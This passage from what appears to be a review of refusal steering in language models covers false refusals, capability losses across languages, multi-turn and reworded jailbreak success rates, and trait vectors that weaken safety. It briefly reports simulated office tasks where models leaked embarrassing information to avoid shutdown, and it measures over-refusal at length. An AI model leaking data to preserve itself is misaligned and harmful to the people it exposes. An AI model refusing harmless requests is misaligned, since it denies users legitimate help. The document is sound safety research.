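The large losses in coding and tool use came from the trained add-ons. Refusal steering had no clear effect on any of the four tests, although the results don't rule one out. The 95% interval for its effect on programming runs from a loss of six points to a gain of about two. The researchers calculated these intervals as if the steered and unsteered runs were independent, which probably makes the intervals wider than necessary.

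Subtracting the handbook version reduced some of the damage. The learned steering vector lowered the tool-use score by about 29 points with the constitution version alone, compared with 13 after the subtraction. Some apparent losses of skill may be refusals. When the researchers trained low-rank adapters directly on the finished chat model, it often declined the programming tasks, and a refusal is scored as a failure, just like broken code.

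MMLU, as scored here, cannot detect this kind of failure. For each question, Lowet and Kurzeja recorded which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability. The model never had to write a reply, so it could score well on a question it would have refused to answer in conversation.

*PatchBench* shows how far knowledge and helpfulness can diverge. Each cell of the next table gives the rise in refusals of harmless variations, then the change in MMLU score, both in percentage points.

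| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request steered | +31.8, −20.8 | +36.0, −21.6 | +49.3, −6.2 | +70.4, −17.2 |
| CAST | +16.2, −3.4 | +7.8, −1.2 | +26.3, −0.1 | +22.0, −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | +14.2, −2.5 | +3.2, −11.9 | +31.8, −5.8 | +12.1, −4.0 |
| AlphaSteer | +4.4, −4.9 | +3.4, −10.3 | +23.3, −2.5 | +4.0, −10.2 |

With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than a tenth of a point on MMLU, but its refusal rate on the harmless variations rose by 26 points. With AdaSteer, Mistral lost almost 12 points on MMLU, but its refusal rate on the harmless variations rose by only three points. Across the 12 results for conditional methods, larger rises in false refusals tended to accompany smaller MMLU losses (correlation about −0.6). Twelve results are too few to establish a rule, but they show that neither test can replace the other.

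AlphaSteer's MMLU losses also show the risk of relying on a single capability test. In experiments by Sheng and colleagues, AlphaSteer left mathematics scores within three points of the unsteered models' scores. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models and training data differed, but a method that is harmless in one setting can evidently lower general knowledge scores by ten points in another.

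In an early study, Arditi and colleagues compared models before and after removing the refusal direction. Their results are sometimes cited as evidence that intervening on refusal does little harm to capability. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (a test of school science) barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently.

Arditi and colleagues noted that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. The drop may therefore reflect lost caution more than lost knowledge. The comparison tests only the removal of refusal, and the losses in *PatchBench* from steering every request suggest that adding refusal can degrade a model much more.

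### Global-MMLU and low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues conclude that their calibrated gate preserves general usefulness in low-resource languages. They base this on accuracy on Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU that covers four of their six low-resource languages. The table shows accuracy before and after gated steering.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
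| Swahili | 26.9%, then 27.8% | 28.9%, then 30.1% | 34.5%, then 34.4% |
| Amharic | 26.2%, then 26.2% | 23.1%, then 23.2% | 30.3%, then 30.8% |
| Sinhala | 28.0%, then 28.2% | 27.7%, then 28.9% | 33.4%, then 33.1% |
| Yoruba | 27.9%, then 28.4% | 23.0%, then 23.0% | 25.3%, then 25.3% |

The scores hardly changed, but most could hardly have fallen because they started near chance. Random guessing on four-choice questions gives about 25%, and nine of the 12 starting scores lie between 23% and 29%. For comparison, *PatchBench* reports 68.3% for Llama-3.1-8B on the English MMLU.

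A simple model of guessing shows how little the test could detect. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score *s* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives

*k* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75

Qwen's 28.0% in Sinhala is the score expected from a model that knows 4% of the answers and guesses the rest. If steering had destroyed all of that knowledge, the score would have fallen by only three points. The equivalent drop in Amharic would have been 1.2 points. Gemma's scores of about 23% in Amharic and Yoruba are slightly below the guessing rate, and a model could get them by choosing the same letter for almost every question. That these scores did not change is therefore almost no evidence that steering is safe.

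Llama's results in Swahili, Sinhala and Amharic are more informative. By the same calculation, it answered about 13%, 11% and 7% of the questions correctly without guessing, so guessing on every question would have lowered its scores by 9.5, 8.4 and 5.3 points. The largest actual drop was 0.3 points, so severe damage is unlikely in these three cases, though the test could still miss a smaller loss.

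Global-MMLU is also a limited test because the classifier should flag few exam questions as harmful, so the gate removes the refusal direction for most of them. The benchmark therefore mainly tests the effect of removing the direction. It provides little evidence about what happens when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless question and the gate steers the model strongly towards refusal. The false refusal rates, which rose in several languages, are better evidence of that.

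A useful test of capability must use tasks that the unsteered model does well in the target language. For Amharic or Yoruba, these might be short reading exercises or everyday requests, and speakers of the language could compare the model's written answers before and after steering. They could also judge whether the answers had become less fluent, which the English perplexity test of Sarvam-30B could not measure.

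### Resistance to attacks

Refusal steering protects well against some attacks and barely against others. Lowet and Kurzeja compared it with a safety prompt (a written instruction to refuse harmful requests) and with their low-rank adapter. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker obtained a specific and convincing answer.

| Attack on Qwen3.5-4B | No defence | Refusal steering | Safety prompt | Low-rank adapter |
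|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed disguises, mean | 35% | 11% | 13% | 4% |
| Best of 75 random alterations | 76% | 24% | 16% | 13% |
| Rewording by another model | 44% | 4% | 26% | 3% |
| Gradual escalation over several messages | 99% | 91% | 96% | 75% |
| Conversation through related topics | 95% | 88% | 90% | 59% |

Steering worked best when the attacker put the whole request in one message. In longer conversations, attacks still succeeded about nine times in ten, perhaps because no single message looked harmful enough for weak steering to cause a refusal. The adapter did better but still failed in most of these conversations, and it made the model worse at coding and tool use. A developer who tests steering only on single messages would greatly overestimate the protection it provides.

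Steering did work better than the safety prompt when the context was long. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of an old book about horses between the safety prompt and the harmful request. The prompt became less effective as the inserted text grew longer, until the model did worse with it than without it. Refusal steering stayed effective because it acts on every token.

It also reduced some harmful actions that nobody had requested. In simulated office tasks, the model leaked embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down in 39% of unsteered runs and 8% of steered ones. This may be a real improvement in behaviour, or the steered model may have done less overall because it was more inclined to refuse.

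### When steering for another trait weakens refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as making them more open or less flattering, and this can accidentally undo safety training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* examines this problem in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each trait, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with one answer that showed the trait and one that did not, then used the average difference between the activations for the two answers as the steering vector.

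They then applied each vector while the model answered 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait and model, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was typically under 15 points. Steering towards flattery or self-awareness generally made the models easier to attack, while steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them harder to attack.

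In the five models larger than 3 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between a trait vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected attack success under one of the templates. In Qwen2.5-32B, a similarity of −0.1 corresponded to a rise in attack success of about 19 points per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relation.

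The predicted effect was larger in the bigger Qwen models, which the researchers interpret as greater sensitivity. But cosine similarity ignores vector length, so longer vectors in those models could also produce the pattern.

False refusals changed in the opposite direction to attack success. In the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector that pointed away from refusal reduced false refusals. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal and increased them sharply. So a model that seems safer after steering for an unrelated trait may just be refusing more requests of every kind.

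To test whether the overlap caused the whole effect, the researchers subtracted the part of each trait vector that lay along the refusal direction and repeated the attacks. In the models above 3 billion parameters, this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. The overlap is still a good warning sign, but it explains only a small part of the effect. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may rebuild the part that was removed.

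Other experiments make it even harder to attribute everything to overlap with the refusal direction. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random directions, which are almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, led models to answer some harmful requests that they normally refuse. Directions for innocent concepts, such as a country or a brand, had the same effect. Different directions led models to answer different requests, so a developer could not simply list the dangerous directions in advance.

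The effect also varied by language. For Llama-3.1-8B, compliance reached about 12% for Russian and 10% for Turkish, but only about 2% for French and 1% for Arabic. The order of the languages probably depends on the model.

Lowet and Kurzeja found similar evidence with the steering vector learned from the handbook on careful work. The vector was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, yet it raised the success rate of attacks reworded by another model from 44% to almost 100%. Reversing the vector also weakened the model's defences, so a general disturbance of the activations is a more likely explanation than the vector simply pointing away from refusal.

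These results complicate the use of random directions as controls, because a random direction may reduce refusals in one model and increase them in another, as it did in Sarvam-30B. They also mean that a developer who repairs refusal and later adds a vector for tone or personality needs to repeat the safety tests with both interventions active.

### Reducing the safety cost

Li and Kasneci tried to keep the intended effect of a trait vector while removing its cost to safety. They call their method CAST, although it is unrelated to conditional activation steering. Instead of assuming that the standard refusal direction is responsible, they search for the direction **r** whose ablation from the trait vector helps most. The search adjusts **r** to minimise

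*L*(safety) + λ₁(*L*(trait) − ε₁) + λ₂(*L*(false refusal) − ε₂)

The first term measures how much less likely steering makes the model to refuse harmful requests. The second measures how far its replies to trait questions move from those produced by the original vector, and the third measures any added tendency to refuse harmless requests. The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ set how much change is acceptable, and ε₂ is zero. If a change exceeds its tolerance, the corresponding weight λ increases and the search prioritizes reducing that change; otherwise λ falls and the search can prioritize safety.

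The researchers tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows attack success averaged over these three traits and seven conditions, six with a jailbreak and one without.

| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original trait vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
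| Trait vector without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Trait vector without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction eliminated most or all of the added risk, including for three kinds of attack not used in the search. Removing the standard refusal direction helped much less, especially in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama. The corrected vectors still changed the intended traits. On average, they kept 88% of the original effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models.

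In both Qwen models, attack success fell below the unsteered level. The method's safety term rewards any increase in the probability of refusing harmful requests, even beyond the original level. False refusals on XSTest rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model, so the added refusals were fairly selective.

That selectivity depended on the limits built into the search. Li and Kasneci removed these limits one at a time for the corrigibility vector in Llama. The original vector had raised attack success by 18.4 points. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, with the trait scored from 0 to 10.

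| Limits used in the search | Attack success | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait effect and false refusals | +1.6 points | +1.8 | −1.8 points |
| Trait effect only | +0.2 points | +1.5 | +13.2 points |
| False refusals only | −0.7 points | −1.3 | +9.8 points |
| Neither | −0.7 points | −4.2 | +50.4 points |

Removing both limits lowered attack success by only about two points, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the trait moved in the wrong direction. The top row supports Li and Kasneci's description of the safety cost as separable from the useful effect, but the other rows show that this separation is easily lost. A search that selected only for low attack success would have chosen a model that refused about half of the harmless requests.

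The remedy has so far worked in three models, for traits the researchers chose because they are easy to steer. They also tried it on other traits. Their main tests of attacks and false refusals do not compare languages. Refusal directions often transfer between languages, so a direction learned from English prompts might also protect refusal in Swahili or Tamil, but this needs testing with harmful and harmless requests in those languages.

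## Uneven effects across languages and on the language of the answer

Steering a deployed model changes its behaviour in every language its users write in, including those where it already refused reliably. The same method can restore refusals in Igala, do almost nothing useful in Swahili and apparently remove them in Arabic. Strong steering can also garble a reply or switch it into another language, and a simple count of refusals may miss both effects.

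### LSR-Anchoring in six languages

Faruna's LSR-Anchoring, a method proposed for low-resource African languages, clamps a refusal direction estimated from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts. Faruna tests four models in six languages, with 100 harmful requests in each language (90 in Igala) and 50 harmless ones.

The table gives the main results for three of the models. Each cell shows the rise in the refusal rate on harmful requests, in percentage points, then the share of harmless requests refused after steering.

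| Language | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | +75, 6% | +49, 6% | +100, not measured |
| Yoruba | +25, 8% | +35, 24% | +100, not measured |
| Hausa | not reported | +51, 50% | +96, not measured |
| Igbo | not reported | +38, 10% | +99, not measured |
| Swahili | not reported | +11, 12% | not reported |
| Arabic | not reported | −10, 0% | −20, not measured |

Mistral in Igala has the best measured balance, but the same clamping level produced only a third of the gain in Yoruba. After steering, Qwen refused 13% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones in Swahili, so steering hardly repaired its refusal behavior. The gains in the smaller models are upper limits, because most of the refusals Faruna checked in them only expressed uncertainty about the language.

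In Llama-3.1-70B, a gain of 100 points means the unsteered model refused none of the harmful requests and the steered model refused all of them. An unsteered rate of zero is plausible, since *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the closely related Llama-3.3-70B never refused a Yoruba prompt. Most of the steered model's refusals in Yoruba and Igala were genuine, so this result is the best evidence that an English direction can produce real refusals in these languages, though how many false refusals it adds is unknown.

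### The collapse in Llama-3-8B

The fourth model, Llama-3-8B, refused almost everything. The next table shows its results with the usual difference of means and with a sparse variant, which clamps the direction of a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. Faruna chose that feature because it was strongly active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones.

| Language | Harmful refused before steering | Gain, difference of means | Sum of the two | Harmless refused, difference of means | Gain, sparse feature |
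|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 14% | +81 | 95% | 100% | +6 |
| Hausa | 22% | +82 | 104% | 98% | +53 |
| Igbo | 30% | +80 | 110% | 100% | +70 |
| Igala | 16% | +81 | 97% | 100% | +62 |
| Swahili | 46% | +62 | 108% | 100% | +20 |
| Arabic | 90% | +21 | 111% | 96% | −48 |

Four of the sums exceed 100%, which is impossible under Faruna's definition of the gain as the number of extra refusals divided by the number of harmful requests. Either the difference-of-means runs started from lower rates (at most 18% in Hausa and 79% in Arabic) than those stated, or Faruna calculated the gains differently, so the exact gains are unreliable. The collapse is still clear from a direct count, in which the steered model refused at least 48 of 50 harmless requests in every language.

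The sparse variant, which Faruna presents as the solution, has smaller gains in every language in the table and almost none in Yoruba, though Faruna describes the gains as similar. A higher clamping level raised the gain in Igala to 84 points, which would mean that the model refused all 90 harmful requests. Faruna also says that the sparse variant avoids the collapse on harmless requests, but did not measure how many of them it refused.

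The paper argues instead that a KL divergence below 1 rules out a collapse. But the sparse variant's KL divergence was 1.35 in Igala and 2.35 in Igbo, so this argument does not cover two of the variant's three largest gains. A low value does not rule out a collapse either. In Qwen, clamping the difference of means in Hausa gave a KL divergence of only 0.49, yet the model refused half of the harmless requests. KL divergence averages over many possible changes in the next token, and a modest average shift can be enough to turn an answer into a refusal.

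### Does steering make Arabic less safe?

The published Arabic results support a narrower claim than Faruna's conference abstract, which states that the method fails in Arabic in every model and at every steering level and calls this a geometric failure. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-70B. In Qwen, it fell from 11% to 1% at the highest level and did not change at the lowest. In Llama-3-8B, the sparse variant lowered it by 5 points at level 2 and by 83 points at level 8. The difference-of-means variant raised it by a reported 21 points in the same model, but the model also refused nearly all harmless requests. There is no Arabic figure for Mistral.

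The fall in Qwen's refusals is too one-sided to be chance, since at least ten disappeared and at most one new one appeared. The starting rate of 11% is harder to believe, because the same model refused about 84% of harmful Arabic requests in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Different requests could explain part of this gap but probably not all of it.

A fault in counting refusals might explain more. In the earlier benchmark *LSR*, Faruna identified refusals by English phrases such as "I cannot" and treated replies of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals. Faruna lists the risk of counting a refusal in another language as compliance among the benchmark's limitations. The later paper does not describe how it detected refusals. If it used the same phrases, a model that refused in Arabic would appear to comply. The 90% starting refusal rate in Llama-3-8B would then suggest that the model often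 refused Arabic requests in English, and steering that changed the language of a refusal could look like a change in safety. An Arabic speaker could check this by reading the replies.

The geometric explanation is weak as well. Faruna measures drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average activations on harmful prompts in English and in the other language. In Llama-3-8B, Arabic has a drift of 0.90, lower than the 0.95 for Yoruba and Swahili, yet Faruna counts Yoruba among the successes. The measure also compares whole activations rather than the difference between harmful and harmless ones, so it partly reflects the change of language itself. *LSR* uses the same name, "Refusal Centroid Drift", for the share of English refusals lost in another language. Both papers report 0.55 for Igala, although the definition in *LSR* would give 0.61 from its own refusal rates of 90% and 35%.

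Other evidence suggests that the problem lies more in the set-up than in Arabic. In tests by Wang and colleagues, which included Arabic and the same Qwen model, adding an English direction consistently lowered compliance. Faruna instead clamped the direction, two layers before the end of Qwen. Repeating the Arabic test at Wang and colleagues' layer, with a judge that reads Arabic, would show which difference matters.

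Until someone does so, Faruna is right to advise against using the method for Arabic without estimating a direction from Arabic. The Arabic case is also a useful warning, because a developer repairing refusal in Igala or Hausa might not think to test Arabic.

### Which conclusions survive

The paper's claims about side effects are its least reliable. According to the abstract, false refusals in Mistral and Qwen stayed below 8%, but in Qwen they reached 24% in Yoruba and 50% in Hausa. The abstract also reports a loss on MMLU of less than 0.35 points at every effective strength, while the paper's table shows a loss of 0.98 points for Mistral. That is about six of the 572 questions, so the mismatch matters less than the strengths at which Faruna ran MMLU. Faruna tested Mistral at strength 2, but the gains in refusal came at strength 25. For Qwen, the tested strengths went up to 40, but the largest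 gains came at 70.

Faruna did not run the test on Llama-3.1-70B under steering, but infers that the model kept its abilities because its KL divergence was near zero. However, the reported values are 2.58 for Igala and 3.53 for Yoruba, both above the paper's limit of 2.5.

A language's starting refusal rate evidently does not reliably predict how well the method will work, so each language still needs testing. Faruna proposes that languages with a starting rate between 18% and 46% respond best and those below 15% respond poorly. In Qwen, however, the largest gains came in Hausa and Igala, which started at 4% and 2%, while Igbo started at 22% and gained less. Llama-3.1-70B started at zero and gained 100 points.

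The evidence supports some findings. An English direction can raise the number of refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala without any data from those languages, which agrees with Ivanova's findings for Bashkir and Tajik. Clamping the difference of means makes Llama-3-8B unusable at the levels tested. The good balance in Mistral and the genuine refusals in Llama-3.1-70B justify a larger test that includes harmless requests and readers who speak the languages, but not yet deployment.

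### When a strong vector garbles the text

A reply can also fail because it is no longer proper text in the user's language. The most detailed evidence comes from work on steering sentiment rather than refusal. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) used vectors built from lists of positive and negative words to steer three base models, which have had no chat training, towards positive or negative text. The models had three to four billion parameters and continued 1,000 neutral sentences in each of 11 languages.

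As Laurent and colleagues raised the strength of the English vector from 0.5 to 1, the output of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B often became incoherent. They attribute this to the vector's size. The difference between positive and negative words is much larger in English than in a language such as Javanese, so a shift that is ordinary for English can push a Javanese activation far outside its normal range. In Gemma-3-4B, even a vector averaged over all 11 languages had a length of about 5,000, compared with about 2,000 for the Javanese vector. At full strength, Gemma's text in lower-resource languages broke down, while its English remained usable.

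This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers added each vector only to selected coordinates of the activation, so the vectors they applied were far smaller than these lengths suggest. The directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity between English and Javanese of 0.91 to 0.98 in the three models, so a vector can have the right direction for a language and still be too strong for it.

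Text steered with the English vector was not always in the language of the prompt, even at the lower strength of 0.5. The table shows how often it was, according to an automatic classifier.

| Language | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% | 84.1% | 98.6% |
| German | 98.4% | 72.1% | 83.0% |
| Hausa | 90.0% | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| Javanese | 66.0% | 49.1% | 29.9% |
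| Sundanese | 50.3% | 44.8% | 46.6% |

These rates combine the effect of steering with any tendency the models already have to drift into another language. The classifier may also confuse related languages such as Javanese, Sundanese and Indonesian. Even so, measuring only the target behaviour can be misleading. In Javanese, 34.0% of Llama's texts had the intended sentiment, but only 4.7% both had that sentiment and were in Javanese.

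A vector averaged over the 11 languages was smaller and usually more stable. It raised Gemma's rate of success on both counts from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa and from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque. But it lowered success in some of a model's strongest languages, such as Chinese in Qwen, from 53.4% to 48.0%.

Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages needed stronger steering before refusal peaked in Qwen, and Laurent and colleagues found that these languages tolerated less steering. If refusal behaves like sentiment, the range of useful strengths for these languages would be narrow, and for some of them there might be no useful strength.

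The same mismatch may occur with refusal. In Sarvam-30B, the activation difference between harmful and harmless requests was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long in English as in the Indian languages, so adding the whole English difference in one of those languages would overshoot that language's own difference. Nobody has yet shown that this garbles refusals. A simple test would be to apply the same English refusal direction in several languages, once at a fixed strength and once scaled to each language's own difference, and compare the replies for coherence as well as refusal.

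### Changing the language of a refusal

Steering can also change the language of the answer deliberately. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for the direction that best separated two languages at each layer of two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Adding it at layer 18 of Qwen made replies to English prompts 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same size. Removing the direction at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese prompts from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model mostly switched to English. An intervention that accidentally damages the language signal could have the same effect.

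In one example from the study, Llama-3.2-1B refused a harmful request in Spanish, and when Srivastav steered the reply towards English, the model refused in English. Srivastav concludes that language and safety behaviour are independent, and that safety training in English therefore carries over to other languages. A single reply cannot support that conclusion. Llama models refuse most harmful requests in both Spanish and English, so a refusal was likely in either language. The low refusal rates in Yoruba also show that safety training often fails to carry over.

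A more informative test would steer the model towards English on harmful Yoruba requests that it normally answers. If the model began to refuse, something about how it represents Yoruba text would be preventing the refusal. If it still answered, but in English, the language of the reply would not be what prevents it from refusing.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, which covers four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models English requests and applied two vectors together, one to change the language of the reply and one to suppress refusal. This intervention tests whether the two vectors interfere. On average, the combination worked better than written instructions asking for the same two things. The vectors were almost at right angles, which helps explain why neither cancelled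 the other. In Qwen2.5-32B, the combination did worse than language steering alone only in German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers.

Overlap seems to matter for other behaviours too. Kang and colleagues combined the language vector with one for brevity, which overlapped with it slightly in late layers. The results were more erratic and generally worse than with written instructions. They regard the link between overlap and failure as preliminary.

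The findings of Kang and colleagues are encouraging but indirect evidence for a repair. The researchers removed refusal instead of adding it, used only English requests, and studied ten widely used languages, including Arabic, Korean and Portuguese. Later layers can also mix the effects of two directions at right angles, even though the directions do not interfere where they enter the model.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) may explain why the right strength varies so much. It proposes that activations for each language sit in their own basin, a region where small shifts stay small, and that refusals have a basin too. Moving the first activation of a harmless reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and the activations for the following tokens stayed there. Too small a shift would leave the activation where it started, and too large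 a shift could carry it past the basin, so the paper chooses the strength separately for each input.

If steering for refusal switches the language of a reply, adding a second vector to switch it back may not help in the languages where it is most needed. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests how well steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, using harmless questions in 32 languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best general method scored 97.6 out of 100 in Chinese, 49.8 in Swahili and 8.5 in Tibetan. Simply adding an English instruction to respond in the target language scored 83.8 in Swahili and 33.5 in Tibetan.

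The content of an answer can change with its language. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, steered a Gemma model to answer factual questions in English as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. German and Spanish worked best with strong steering in late layers, and Bulgarian with milder steering, sometimes in earlier layers. Manev warns that steering could degrade the model's knowledge, and found it less reliable than prompting the model to adopt the perspective of a speaker of the other language. The study covers facts with several acceptable answers, such as the nationality of someone with two passports, so it isn't direct evidence about refusal. Its results do suggest that settings tuned for one language may not suit another.

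### Checks for every language served

A developer who steers refusal should run these checks in each language that users write in, with the exact layer and strength intended for release, and compare the results with those of the unsteered model:

- **Harmful and harmless requests.** Languages that already had high refusal rates belong in the test, because that is where steering has the most to lose. For ten African languages, including Hausa, Twi, Wolof and Yoruba, *AfriGuard* (2026) provides safe and unsafe prompts and includes human evaluation.
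- **Comprehension.** *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* recommends reporting how often a model understands or engages with requests next to any refusal rate. Asking the model to summarise a sample of requests, as Nawal and colleagues did, is one way to measure this.
- **Language of the reply.** The share of replies in the user's language should be counted separately for refusals and for answers. A refusal in English may look like a success in the results and mean nothing to someone who reads only Hausa. Speakers need to check a sample wherever a classifier might confuse two related languages.
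- **Relevance and coherence.** *CLaS-Bench* combines the share of replies in the right language with a score for relevance, using the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). If 95% of replies are in the right language but their relevance is only 10%, the ordinary average is 52.5% and the harmonic mean is 18%. The relevance score should come from harmless requests, where a good reply is an answer.
- **Capability at full strength.** The model should take these tests at the strength that restores refusal, not at a weaker one.
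- **Exceptions.** If a language gets worse, the developer can lower the strength there or switch steering off. The system then has to identify the language of each request, and the developer should test it on short messages, mixed languages and close relatives such as English and Nigerian Pidgin, since a mistake would apply the wrong setting.

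## Steering compared with retraining and weight editing

Developers can repair refusal by changing a model's weights, through further training or a calculated edit. This usually takes more data or computation beforehand than steering, but the repair adds no computation when the model runs and stays with the model when someone downloads it. Researchers have rarely tested steering and retraining on the same multilingual requests, so the choice depends more on practical constraints than on measured results.

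### Retraining in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained two Llama models that lacked their usual refusals because other people had removed a refusal direction from them. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Their training data was RefusEU, a dataset they built in 12 European languages. Each example contains a harmful request, a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one.

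The table gives the share of harmful test requests that received a harmful answer. The higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, though all six have far more text available than Yoruba or Amharic.

| Training | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
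|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1 | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusal removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Retrained in English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

In the 70B model, English-only training left the lower-resource languages with twice the original model's rate of harmful answers, and the rate in Slovenian was 19.8%. Training in all 12 languages almost eliminated harmful answers. In the 8B model, English-only training did better, according to the figures Krasnodębska and colleagues report, although they describe training in all 12 languages as best for both sizes.

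The English-only set had 2,889 examples and the full set had 34,668, so part of the 70B model's improvement may have come from the extra examples. Language coverage probably mattered too, because the rate was still 5.2% with six times as much data from the higher-resource languages.

Training the 8B model in a single language gave results similar to those for refusal directions, and languages with little data were again poor sources. Training in English reduced harmful answers in Latvian to 6.2%, while training in Latvian reduced them only to 8.1% in Latvian and left them at 35% in English.

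Training in all 12 languages lowered average Global MMLU scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, but other tests showed larger declines. The share of the 8B model's replies that were in the user's language fell from 91% to 68%, and in French it fell to 22%. Another model rated the 70B model's replies to everyday requests from 1 to 5 for how well they did the task, and the average in the lower-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31. This drop is only tentative evidence, because some columns in the published ratings repeat one another exactly, which suggests copying errors.

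Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test for false refusals. RefusEU has no harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so nothing in the training discouraged the models from refusing everything. False refusals could account for some of the drop in ratings.

### Starting from a model without refusal

An ordinary Llama model already refuses most harmful requests in German and fewer in Latvian. If a developer retrains it, the final refusal rates reflect both the old safety training and the new. Removing refusal before retraining makes the model answer harmful requests at a high rate in every language, so later differences between languages mostly reflect the new training.

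This starting point also distorts the results. The model probably still recognises harm after ablation, so retraining may reconnect that existing knowledge to refusal, which is likely to be easier than teaching refusal to a model that never had it.

Removing refusal had also made the 8B model less likely to reply in the user's language. Before any retraining, the altered model did so 91% of the time, and only 74% of the time in Slovak, compared with almost 100% for the original. This may account for some of the later language switching. The rejected answers in RefusEU came from the same altered 70B model that the researchers then retrained. That model therefore learned to avoid its own typical answers, while the 8B model learned to avoid another model's. This may help explain why the two sizes responded so differently.

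Most developers want to repair a model that still refuses well in English. None of these experiments involved retraining such a model on RefusEU, so they do not show how much the data would add.

### Training with translated requests

RefusEU needs two answers to every request in every language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a multilingual consistency loss to safety training in a single language. The model processes the same request in several languages, and the loss is higher when the resulting vectors point in different directions. This pulls translations of the request towards a shared representation, while ordinary training teaches the model how to respond.

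Suppose an English request produces the vector (1, 2, 2). A Swahili translation that produces (2, 4, 4) points the same way, so it adds no loss. One that produces (2, 1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the English vector, and training would push the two directions closer together.

Developers therefore need translated requests but no example answers in the target languages. Bu and colleagues report better multilingual safety across several model architectures and kinds of alignment training, with limited effect on general usefulness. However, the method depends on good translations, because the loss would tie a mistranslated request to an English meaning it does not have.

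### Calculating an edit

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) change weights without training in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. They first tried a form of steering, in which they amplified the activations of English "safety neurons", units in the multilayer perceptrons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. This reduced harmful answers in several languages, but by varying amounts. Lower-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English, and Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to this.

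Their edit instead changes the weights that feed these neurons, so that harmful requests in other languages produce activations like those of their English counterparts. It minimises

‖**X**ₕ**Δ** − **D**‖² + γ‖**X**ₛ**Δ**‖² + λ‖**Δ**‖²

Here **Δ** is the change in weights, **X**ₕ and **X**ₛ contain the neurons' inputs for harmful and harmless requests, and **D** is the gap between the current activations and the English ones. The first term closes that gap, the second keeps the edit from affecting harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. A limit on the rank of **Δ** restricts the edit to a few directions. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit can be computed in one calculation instead of by gradual training.

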